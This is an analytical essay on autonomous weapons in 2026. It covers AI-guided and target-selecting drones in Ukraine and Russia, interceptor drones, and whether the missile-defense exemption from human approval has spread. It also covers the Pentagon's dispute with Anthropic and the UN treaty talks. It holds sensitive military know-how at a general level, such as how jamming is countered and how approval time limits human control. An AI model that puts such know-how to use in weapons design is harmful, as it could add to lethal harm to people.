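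These two figures could describe the same result. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones, 75 get close enough to lock on, and 60 of those hit. The manufacturer can report an 80 percent hit rate by counting only the drones that locked on, while the unit that launched them sees 60 percent. If only 20 of 100 drones hit without guidance, guidance triples the unit's hit rate.

The example also shows why units want guidance. They need five drones for each hit without it and fewer than two with it. If a drone cost $500 and the guidance module $100, the cost per hit would fall from $2,500 to $1,000.

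The module price in that example is realistic. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes the TFL-1, a Ukrainian device that steers a drone through its final 400 to 500 m. The accuracy claims come from the device's developers. One of its three modes uses a neural network tuned for armored vehicles, so the software is already specialized to some extent by target type, although it is designed to assist a pilot's attack.

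Pilots give similar accounts. One with the call sign Mex told Reuters that a strike 20 km away would have been impossible without the added guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). The claim concerns a single strike but is plausible, because an antenna 10 m up would have lost a low-flying drone at that distance even without jamming.

Neither side appears to have published a fair test, in which the same pilots attack similar targets under similar jamming, with guidance on only some of the drones. Part of the reported gain may instead come from experienced units getting the guidance modules first, or from pilots saving guided drones for targets that are easy to lock onto.

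Hit rates are also weak evidence of whether the target was the right one. Mex's drone hit what "appeared to be" a Russian tank. If it was a decoy, the strike would still count as a hit unless somebody checked.

### How common each kind is in 2026

Terminal guidance is now common. It reached FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and fixed-wing drones that fly well behind the front in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. In August 2026, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment told the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал that drones able to finish a mission after losing their link were becoming more common (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*). Russia uses similar software in several drone models.

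Drones under full human control were still far more common early in the year and caused most battlefield wounds, according to *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of a New York Times report. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target.

Software that selects targets is rarer and harder to document. CSIS wrote in July 2026 that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia's V2U attack drone came closest. The same paper says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true because, for CSIS, end-to-end autonomy requires a drone to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. A drone that follows a preset route and then picks a fuel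 tank does not meet that standard, but it is an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition.

A drone that chose its own target appears to have killed three civilians on July 6 in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. People had programmed a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that resembles a model airplane, to fly to a particular gas station and, once close, to choose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks.

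The physical evidence for autonomy is fairly strong. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that reporting, the drones had cameras but no antennas, and none in the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. Because the Russians had not encrypted the data, investigators could view the stored terrain images and the code that, they said, showed which objects the drone would attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, but these showed two other drones from the Zaporizhzhia attacks, and the interpretation of the code comes from Ukrainian officials.

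The deaths are weaker evidence about how well the software chooses targets. The drone hit a wall on its way to the gas station and exploded before reaching the tanks. A navigation error killed these people, near a civilian site that Russian operators had selected, and a drone programmed to hit fixed coordinates could have done the same. Arguably, the gas station was the target and the software chose only the aim point. The counterargument is that the software was looking for a type of object, and nobody could have stopped it if it had found a similar tank next door.

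The drones without antennas were designed to operate without a radio link, not to fall back on autonomy after losing one. This makes them immune to jamming and gives defenders no radio signal to detect, but it means no one can veto an attack after launch. The design also removes the need for a pilot near the front, where pilots have become prime targets.

Later reports suggest that Russia is expanding the effort, but they don't show by how much. Ukrainian officials say the Zaporizhzhia tests began in May. In late August, Russian deputy defense minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov said, without giving numbers, that the country's forces were giving special attention to AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves, according to the state agency Sputnik's Chinese-language report *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026).

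In September, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's president, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine with the V2U and the new Molniya, and that its software could recognize a soldier by the presence of a weapon. His statement appears in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet RT. RT had reason to publicize it, but a Ukrainian adviser's admission that Ukraine does not yet use such drones in large numbers carries some weight.

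The newest survey, Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, published in Ukraine in November, is more cautious. It treats Russian drones and missiles that keep homing after losing their link as an established threat, but cites Ukrainian intelligence as the source of reports that some weapons search for their own targets. It also notes that American Tomahawk missiles were already matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s. Software that recognizes a type of object is newer.

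Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian team sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) identifies the source as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer who wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy and described the test at a press event at a Ukrainian embassy.

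The test comes closest to software deciding whether to attack, but the order to destroy everything left the software little to decide. People had already chosen to attack everyone in the area when they launched the drones.

### Getting the link back

Ukraine and Russia both put a great deal of effort into keeping pilots connected to their drones, rather than moving most of their drones toward choosing their own targets. This suggests that jamming does not force militaries to let drones choose targets.

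Fiber-optic drones have no radio signal to jam, because commands and video travel through a thin glass cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 they made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The share may differ in Ukraine's other forces.

According to Molloy, Beskrestnov first documented Russian fiber-optic drones in combat in March 2024, and Ukrainians copied them within a week. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that a local company had built one in 2022, when 500 m of cable cost $1,000. Cheaper cable made the idea practical. By January 2026 the usual range was 15 to 25 km, and ranges of 40 to 50 km have been reported since.

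At 60 km/h, a 20 km flight takes 20 minutes. A pilot controlling the drone through a cable can watch the target for much of that time and turn away at the last second. Pilots also land these drones beside a road and wait for a vehicle, which gives them even longer to decide. The cable gives pilots closer control than radio did, but it does not make the drones less deadly, because they can also reach soldiers sheltering in basements and tunnels where a radio signal would fail.

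The cable's weight reduces the explosive a drone can carry, and the cable snags on trees. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Around the city of Pokrovsk, discarded cable wrapped around the wheels of vehicles and stopped the vehicles. The cable can also break, which cuts the pilot's link to the drone.

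Changing frequencies helps radio-controlled drones avoid jamming. In 2023 most of them used two bands, around 868 and 915 MHz. By 2025 they used frequencies from roughly 300 to 1,200 MHz. If a jammer that once covered 50 MHz must spread the same power over 900 MHz, its power at any one frequency falls to an eighteenth. The distance at which it can drown out a given signal varies with the square root of power, so that distance falls to less than a quarter. Defenders can buy more jammers, but Molloy found that they did not have enough to cover the whole range along the front. Digital links that hop between frequencies are even harder to jam.

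Relays extend radio links over longer distances and around terrain. A relay drone hovering at 100 m would extend the 19 km horizon in the earlier example to about 47 km. Some drones carry SIM cards and use Ukraine's own mobile phone networks. One interviewee described a more direct method, where a unit sends one drone to destroy the jammer and the rest follow.

These remedies weaken the claim that jamming makes autonomy unavoidable. But every fiber-optic drone still needs a pilot and usually a team, so an army short of people would want drones that find their own targets even without jamming.

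### Interceptor drones and gun turrets

Ukraine's air defense shows how far a military can automate flying while a person still chooses the target. Its main problem is the number of Shahed-type attack drones. Russia launched about 5,300 of them in October 2025, according to CSIS. Interceptor drones cost $1,000 to $5,000 each, compared with around $35,000 for a Shahed. They usually ram the target or explode beside it.

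Ukraine's forces first used an FPV drone to destroy a fixed-wing drone in February 2024. Molloy reports that by May 2026 Ukraine's defenses were stopping 92 percent of Shahed-type drones, though that figure also includes drones stopped by guns, missiles and jamming.

Early interceptor drone pilots had to steer by hand into fast-moving targets at night. In 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, announced a new system that automates 95 percent of the interception process, from launch to destruction. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* and Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* both rely on Fedorov's Telegram post, so they count as one source. According to the post, the system has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. An operator watches the targets in real time, selects one and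 gives the command, and the interceptor does the rest.

The remaining 5 percent therefore includes the approval. The weapon is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions, despite the word "autonomously" in the headline. The percentage measures how many steps the software performs, not which steps matter most.

Keeping human approval adds little time here. The October total averages 171 drones a day. If one person flew every interception by hand at ten minutes each, the flying would take more than 28 hours. Approving 171 targets at ten seconds each would take less than half an hour. A real raid is concentrated in a few hours and spread across many crews, but the ratio of flying time to approval time is the same. A Shahed is also slow enough that an operator who sees it 30 km away has time to check the target twice.

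A mistake by an interceptor drone also tends to do less harm than one by Patriot, because the wrong object it destroys will often be a friendly drone. The exception is when it hits a crewed aircraft hunting the same Shaheds.

Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that requires people only at the last step, "for now", according to Small Wars Journal. The size of the battery explains why that may change. If all 64 pursued separate targets at once, one operator who spent ten seconds approving each would need almost 11 minutes. The designers could add operators, let one approval cover a group, or remove the approval step.

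There is little public evidence on automated gun turrets. A 2024 New York Times report in the NZ Herald describes an automated weapon with a gun turret from the Ukrainian company Roboneers. It is unclear how many such turrets Ukraine's forces have, or whether crews approve each burst when firing at drones. Using a turret against drones raises roughly the same questions as Phalanx, but using one against infantry would fall outside the US exemption for supervised defenses.

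### What Ukrainian officials want to keep

Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal. In 2025, a specialist who had spoken with several branches of the military said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that all of them wanted a person in the loop because the software produced too many false positives. That objection weakens as the software improves, whereas an objection on principle to machines choosing human targets would not.

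Ukrainian officials have described different goals for autonomy. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defense ministry's AI center, told the Associated Press in April 2026 that "it's not about reaching 100% autonomy", in an interview that Newsday carried. He said the goal was better coordination and faster decisions. The same month, Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the president's office, called for drones that can identify targets independently, according to Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026). The two positions may be compatible, because identifying a target is a step short of attacking it.

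Fedorov, the minister, went further in June, telling the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN that the next step was "when cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. He expected Russia to eventually find a defense against Ukraine's current medium-range drones, and thought autonomy would be the answer. More broadly, he argued for saving Ukrainian soldiers by replacing most frontline infantry with sensors, drones and automated turrets. Some of Ukraine's generals considered such ideas naïve.

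President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), the former minister said that Ukraine had carried out test strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it. The strikes seem to conflict with a rule against fully autonomous targeting, unless the rule exempts tests or the military interprets "final stage" narrowly. Fedorov described the tests as progress and did not mention a waiver.

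## Has the exception made for missile defense spread?

The US exemption for supervised air defenses and the Russian drones that pick their own targets in Ukraine could be two stages of one development, or they could be unrelated. Whether the exception has spread can be examined by checking for four changes. The range of targets may have widened from missiles to drones, crewed aircraft and people. The area defended may have grown from that around one ship to that covered by a network. Operators may have gone from approving each shot to vetoing shots, and then to only activating the system. Automatic fire may also have moved from defense to attack. Even where a change has happened, missile defense may not be the cause.

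### How a standard could fall unnoticed

Bode and Watts make the most developed argument that missile defense is the cause. They call human control of air defenses "meaningless" in two senses. The systems are too fast and the tasks too complex for operators to deliberate, and control has come to mean less over time.

The exception could spread through small steps. A military automates tracking, then the ranking of threats, then firing, and each step looks like a modest improvement to a system that people already accept. Once dozens of militaries work this way, people come to regard a supervisor with a screen and a few seconds to act as normal human control. Bode and Watts call this an emerging norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate that policymakers never stated. Diplomats in Geneva only began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and Bode and Watts fear that existing practice will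 undercut any standard they write.

One proposal sets three conditions for real control. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's output. They should also be able to abort. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 could abort, but its training and isolation kept it from meeting any of the three conditions.

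The evidence shows more clearly that the standard is low than that it has fallen. The catalogue of 28 systems describes what each can do, but not how operators' work changed over the decades. One of the four case studies is Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators never publicly identified the crew that fired the missile, so the case reveals little about how much the crew relied on automation.

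An unspoken norm is also hard to disprove, although the US military's return to human approval of Patriot shots after 2003 is evidence against this one. Bode and Watts acknowledge that accidents led to tactical changes but consider them too small, because nobody reconsidered whether to keep adding automation. Part of the norm was also stated openly, in the Pentagon's 2012 directive exempting supervised defenses.

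### The case that the limits have held

The opposing view is that automatic air defense is a special case with stable limits. The best evidence for it comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war and wants strict new rules on autonomous weapons. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can step in.

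Legally, an anti-ship missile is a military objective "by nature", so its status does not change between the moment a captain turns on the automatic mode and the moment the gun fires. A civilian truck is a military objective only while it serves a military purpose, such as carrying ammunition, and may be a civilian object again an hour later. Software that identifies targets by speed, shape or heat cannot detect that change. People can change status even faster, for example by surrendering. On this reasoning, an exception for missiles does not support one for trucks, and still less one for people.

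Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, instead draws the boundary by environment. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. In close ground combat they would face scenes that call for judgment, such as a child crouching by a road who might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy. Ramos authorized fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

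The story does not fit this argument well, because a person with good information made the mistake. Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the sensors might have changed the outcome, and objects only to letting the software decide. The sky is also sometimes more complicated than Ramos suggests, as the Vincennes and Patriot crews found. A boundary based on the amount of harmless traffic is more convincing, and by that measure an empty desert may suit automatic fire better than the air above a busy airport.

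### Have the targets widened?

The table compares six weapons on the four possible changes. Golden Dome is a planned nationwide missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, and MADIS is a US Marine Corps drone defense.

| Weapon | Targets | Place | Human role at its most automatic | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | People or vehicles | A minefield | Activation only | Defense or attack |
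| Phalanx, from 1980 | Mainly missiles | Around one ship | Activation and veto | Defense |
| Patriot, from 1984 | Aircraft, later also missiles | Around a base or city | Activation and veto | Defense |
| MADIS with added autonomy, contract in 2025 | Drones and other aircraft | On land, or on a ship's deck | Unclear | Defense |
| Golden Dome's orbital interceptors, planned | Long-range missiles | Above the attacker's territory | Unclear | Defense |
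| Russian Molniya drone, 2026 | A type of object | A city | Activation only | Attack |

The exception has not spread in order from missiles to drones to crewed aircraft to people. Patriot could engage aircraft before it could engage missiles, and the best-documented change for crewed aircraft, after 2003, is toward more human control.

Automatic fire on people is also older than automatic missile defense. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and armies laid them long before Phalanx existed. Militaries put far fewer limits on mines than on air defenses, and the harm to civilians led states to restrict mines and then to ban antipersonnel mines by treaty. This history is a warning about using automatic weapons without limits, but it isn't evidence that the exception for missile defense spread.

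The exception has spread most clearly to drones. MADIS combines radar, cameras and jammers with a 30 mm gun and Stinger missiles. In March 2025 Anduril won a $200 million contract to give it more autonomy and a small interceptor drone, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. Drones are machines, as missiles are, so extending the exception to them does little to weaken the argument for a bounded exception. Whatever else may be flying near the drone poses a harder problem.

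### Have the places widened?

Air defense networks date back to SAGE, but US policy did not exempt automatic fire by a weapon some distance from what it protects until 2023.

A weapon with a longer range has more harmless aircraft within reach, because the area it covers grows with the square of its range. Suppose there is on average one civilian aircraft for every 10,000 km² of sky. A gun with a range of 5 km covers 79 km², and the chance that a civilian aircraft is inside that area at any given moment is less than 1 percent. A launcher with a range of 50 km covers about 7,850 km², which will contain 0.8 civilian aircraft on average.

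In the ICRC's reading of the law, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person makes a decision. On this reading, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is on. This is feasible for a short-range gun at sea, but much harder for a defense network covering a populated coast.

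Automatic guns put more bystanders at risk on land than at sea. Defense One notes that a ship's gun in open water could cause a disaster among bystanders but is unlikely to. The same gun beside a town would drop its missed shots on streets. American commanders also want counter-drone weapons at bases inside the United States, where unauthorized drones have become common. The November memo on counter-drone approvals that Vincent reported does not by itself authorize firing without human involvement.

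Golden Dome would extend the exception over the largest area and into outer space. The plans include interceptors in orbit that would strike a missile while its engines are still burning. A solid-fuel long-range missile burns for about three minutes. If satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it, 35 seconds remain for approval. An operator who takes ten seconds to approve each shot could approve three in that time, so a launch of ten missiles at once would push the designers toward letting the operator only veto shots or only activate the system.

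The target would still be a missile, and few aircraft fly at the height of the intercept. But a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts also rises on a burning engine and could look like a missile, and a mistaken shot would happen over another country, perhaps a nuclear-armed one. The existing US exemption would probably not cover such a system, because it applies to "local" defense, and a shield for a whole country is hard to call local. Without the exemption, an automatic mode would need senior review.

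### Has the human role shrunk?

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argued for a smaller human role at a conference in August 2025. He said the military would like a system that could positively identify a threat and "auto-select the right interceptor". "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said, arguing that enemy drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm current defenses.

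In the quoted remarks, Gainey asks for less than the article's headline implies. Choosing the interceptor is weapon assignment, which computers in Aegis and similar systems already do. The description of the system destroying threats without involving a human comes from Defense One's paraphrase. Defense One, not Gainey, also cited Phalanx as proof that the technology "isn't actually new". Bode and Watts describe this mechanism, in which an accepted practice at sea makes a new one on land look familiar.

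Whether the military has to remove human approval depends on the size of the swarm and the crew. Suppose small drones appear 3 km away at 100 km/h and the defenders want to stop them 500 m out. The drones cover that distance in 90 seconds. If tracking takes ten seconds and the interceptor's flight takes two, 78 seconds remain, enough for each operator to give seven approvals. Three operators could handle 20 drones, but 100 drones would need 15 operators. Extra operators, group approvals and earlier warning are alternatives to removing the person. Gainey also put more weight on adding sensors, intelligence and people than on autonomous weapons alone.

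The new Autonomous Warfare Command is weaker evidence of a shrinking human role than its name suggests. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the military. The team preparing it, Project Agincourt, has until October 1, 2027, to bring it to initial operation. A November 30 memo gave its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on each shot than the enemy does. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by January 7. The memo calls for new legal authority from Congress, but notes that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers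 if Congress does not act.

The announced mission doesn't change who approves a shot, and many of the drones the command will buy may have pilots. The command could weaken or strengthen human control. Pressure to win the cost exchange favors cheap weapons with small crews. But Hegseth also announced new career fields for people who work with autonomous systems. If those keep operators in the same job for years, they would address Hawley's complaint that the Army reassigned Patriot crews before they became proficient.

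The human role has clearly shrunk in some cases outside the United States. With Russian drones that have no antennas, people do nothing after activation, but the drones' designers were responding to jamming, not to incoming missiles. The histories of Patriot and Phalanx suggest no steady decline in the human role in air defense.

### Has defense become attack?

Whether a weapon is used for defense or offense matters less in law than in politics. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence", so a shot that protects a ship has to meet the same rules as a raid. The ICRC is concerned with the type of target and who is nearby. It says the trends that "risk eroding" existing limits include the development of offensive autonomous weapons, such as loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target.

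A small software change could extend an air defense system to automatic attacks on ground targets. The equations that predict where a rocket will land can be run backward to estimate where it came from. A military could send that estimate to a drone that strikes the launcher, and describe the system as defensive because it fires only after an attack. But the launcher might be in a street or a schoolyard, and its crew might already have left. Under the US exemptions, the interceptor could fire without senior review, but the automatic strike on the launcher would probably need it.

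Software that links many weapons makes such connections easier. CSIS proposes that the Pentagon count targeting software as an autonomous weapon in its own right whenever it can select and engage targets after activation, even if it runs far from the weapons it directs. CSIS argues that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by who selects the target, while officials still tend to look for a physical object such as a drone. Software that assigned targets to a hundred ordinary drones would make the lethal decisions, but a review of each drone could miss it.

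This proposal would tighten the rules in one respect, by applying them to more systems. Older defenses fit the wider definition too, since the Aegis computer already ranks threats and, in its automatic setting, fires at them. But CSIS also urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, and expects this software to carry out the full sequence from detection to firing "on both offense and defense". The existing exemptions would determine how much of the defensive use anyone reviewed.

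Automatic engagement has moved into attack weapons, but most of that change did not start with missile defense. It came through homing missiles, mines, and drones that had to keep working when jammed. Missile defense is linked to these weapons more by the arguments made about them than by their engineering.

### The missile as an argument

Missile defense came up in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contract limits on fully autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported in February that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military could use the company's Claude model to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defense official said Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called that account false and said it had agreed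 to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

Michael later used Golden Dome as an example in an interview, describing a hypersonic missile that would leave about 90 seconds to respond. He thought automatic fire in space carried little risk. Amodei said publicly that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them.

The two accounts of the conversation cannot both be right. If Anthropic's is correct, missile defense was never the point of disagreement, but if the official's is correct, the Pentagon had a practical complaint, since a commander with 90 seconds cannot phone a supplier. Either way, missile defense is the easiest case for automation, while the terms the Pentagon wanted covered any lawful use, including attacks on the ground. The need to stop incoming missiles justifies an exception for missile defense, but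 the other uses would need a separate argument.

The court cases concerned the government's measures against Anthropic, not automatic missile defense. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Anthropic's federal contract ended on February 27, and a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay.

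### Existing air defenses in the treaty talks

Neither the ICRC nor the UN talks in Geneva exclude automatic air defenses from the category of autonomous weapons. The ICRC names close-in guns like Phalanx as examples. A 2021 Defense One article on the ICRC's position described these guns as autonomous weapons that exist in "extremely limited circumstances".

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts all others. The restrictions would limit the types of target and the duration and area of operation, allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and require supervision that allows timely intervention. Phalanx on the open sea would probably meet most of them, though a veto that must be used within a few seconds may not count as timely. Iron Dome's automatic mode would have more trouble, because Iron Dome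 exists to protect towns. Read literally, the rule on civilians would bar the automatic mode where it saves the most civilians, so negotiators would need to say whether the rule refers to people near the target or people near the weapon.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the convention's expert group, covers systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Because the draft says "can," it would include a Patriot battery even when its crew has set it to require approval. Under the draft, a system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters, so an Aegis crew's doctrine statements would not exempt the ship.

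The draft leaves room to exclude "certain types of systems" later, so an exemption remains possible. Its practical measures resemble what careful air defense crews already do. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, and be able to deactivate it in time. Most of these measures are worded as things states "should" do, not as requirements.

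In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). According to a Washington Post investigation summarized by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (谭, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, 2026), American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the text in a closed meeting on the last day. These included requirements that systems work predictably and reliably, and that a person review military targets identified by AI before a strike.

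The review requirement would have been difficult for automatic air defenses to meet. If "AI" included older rule-based software, no Phalanx gun could have complied, because it cannot wait for a person to examine the missile. This is a plausible reason for the United States to object, though the summary does not include its diplomats' arguments. Drafters could have kept the requirement and exempted incoming missiles, but deleting it removed the protection for every other kind of target as well.

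The convention's review conference in November then had to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The United States and Russia have argued that existing law is enough.

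*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the wording changed through the final night. An early proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority backing. By two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, it had become a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

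Other accounts agree on the result but divide the blame differently. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and notes that the parties left open whether any future measures would be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

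Countries therefore still set their own standards. The Cove lists "appropriate levels of human judgment" for the United States, "appropriate human oversight" for the United Kingdom, and "meaningful human control" in a 2025 statement by 42 states. Only the last comes close to what Bode and Watts want, and its supporters would still have to decide whether a supervisor with five seconds to stop an interceptor has meaningful control.
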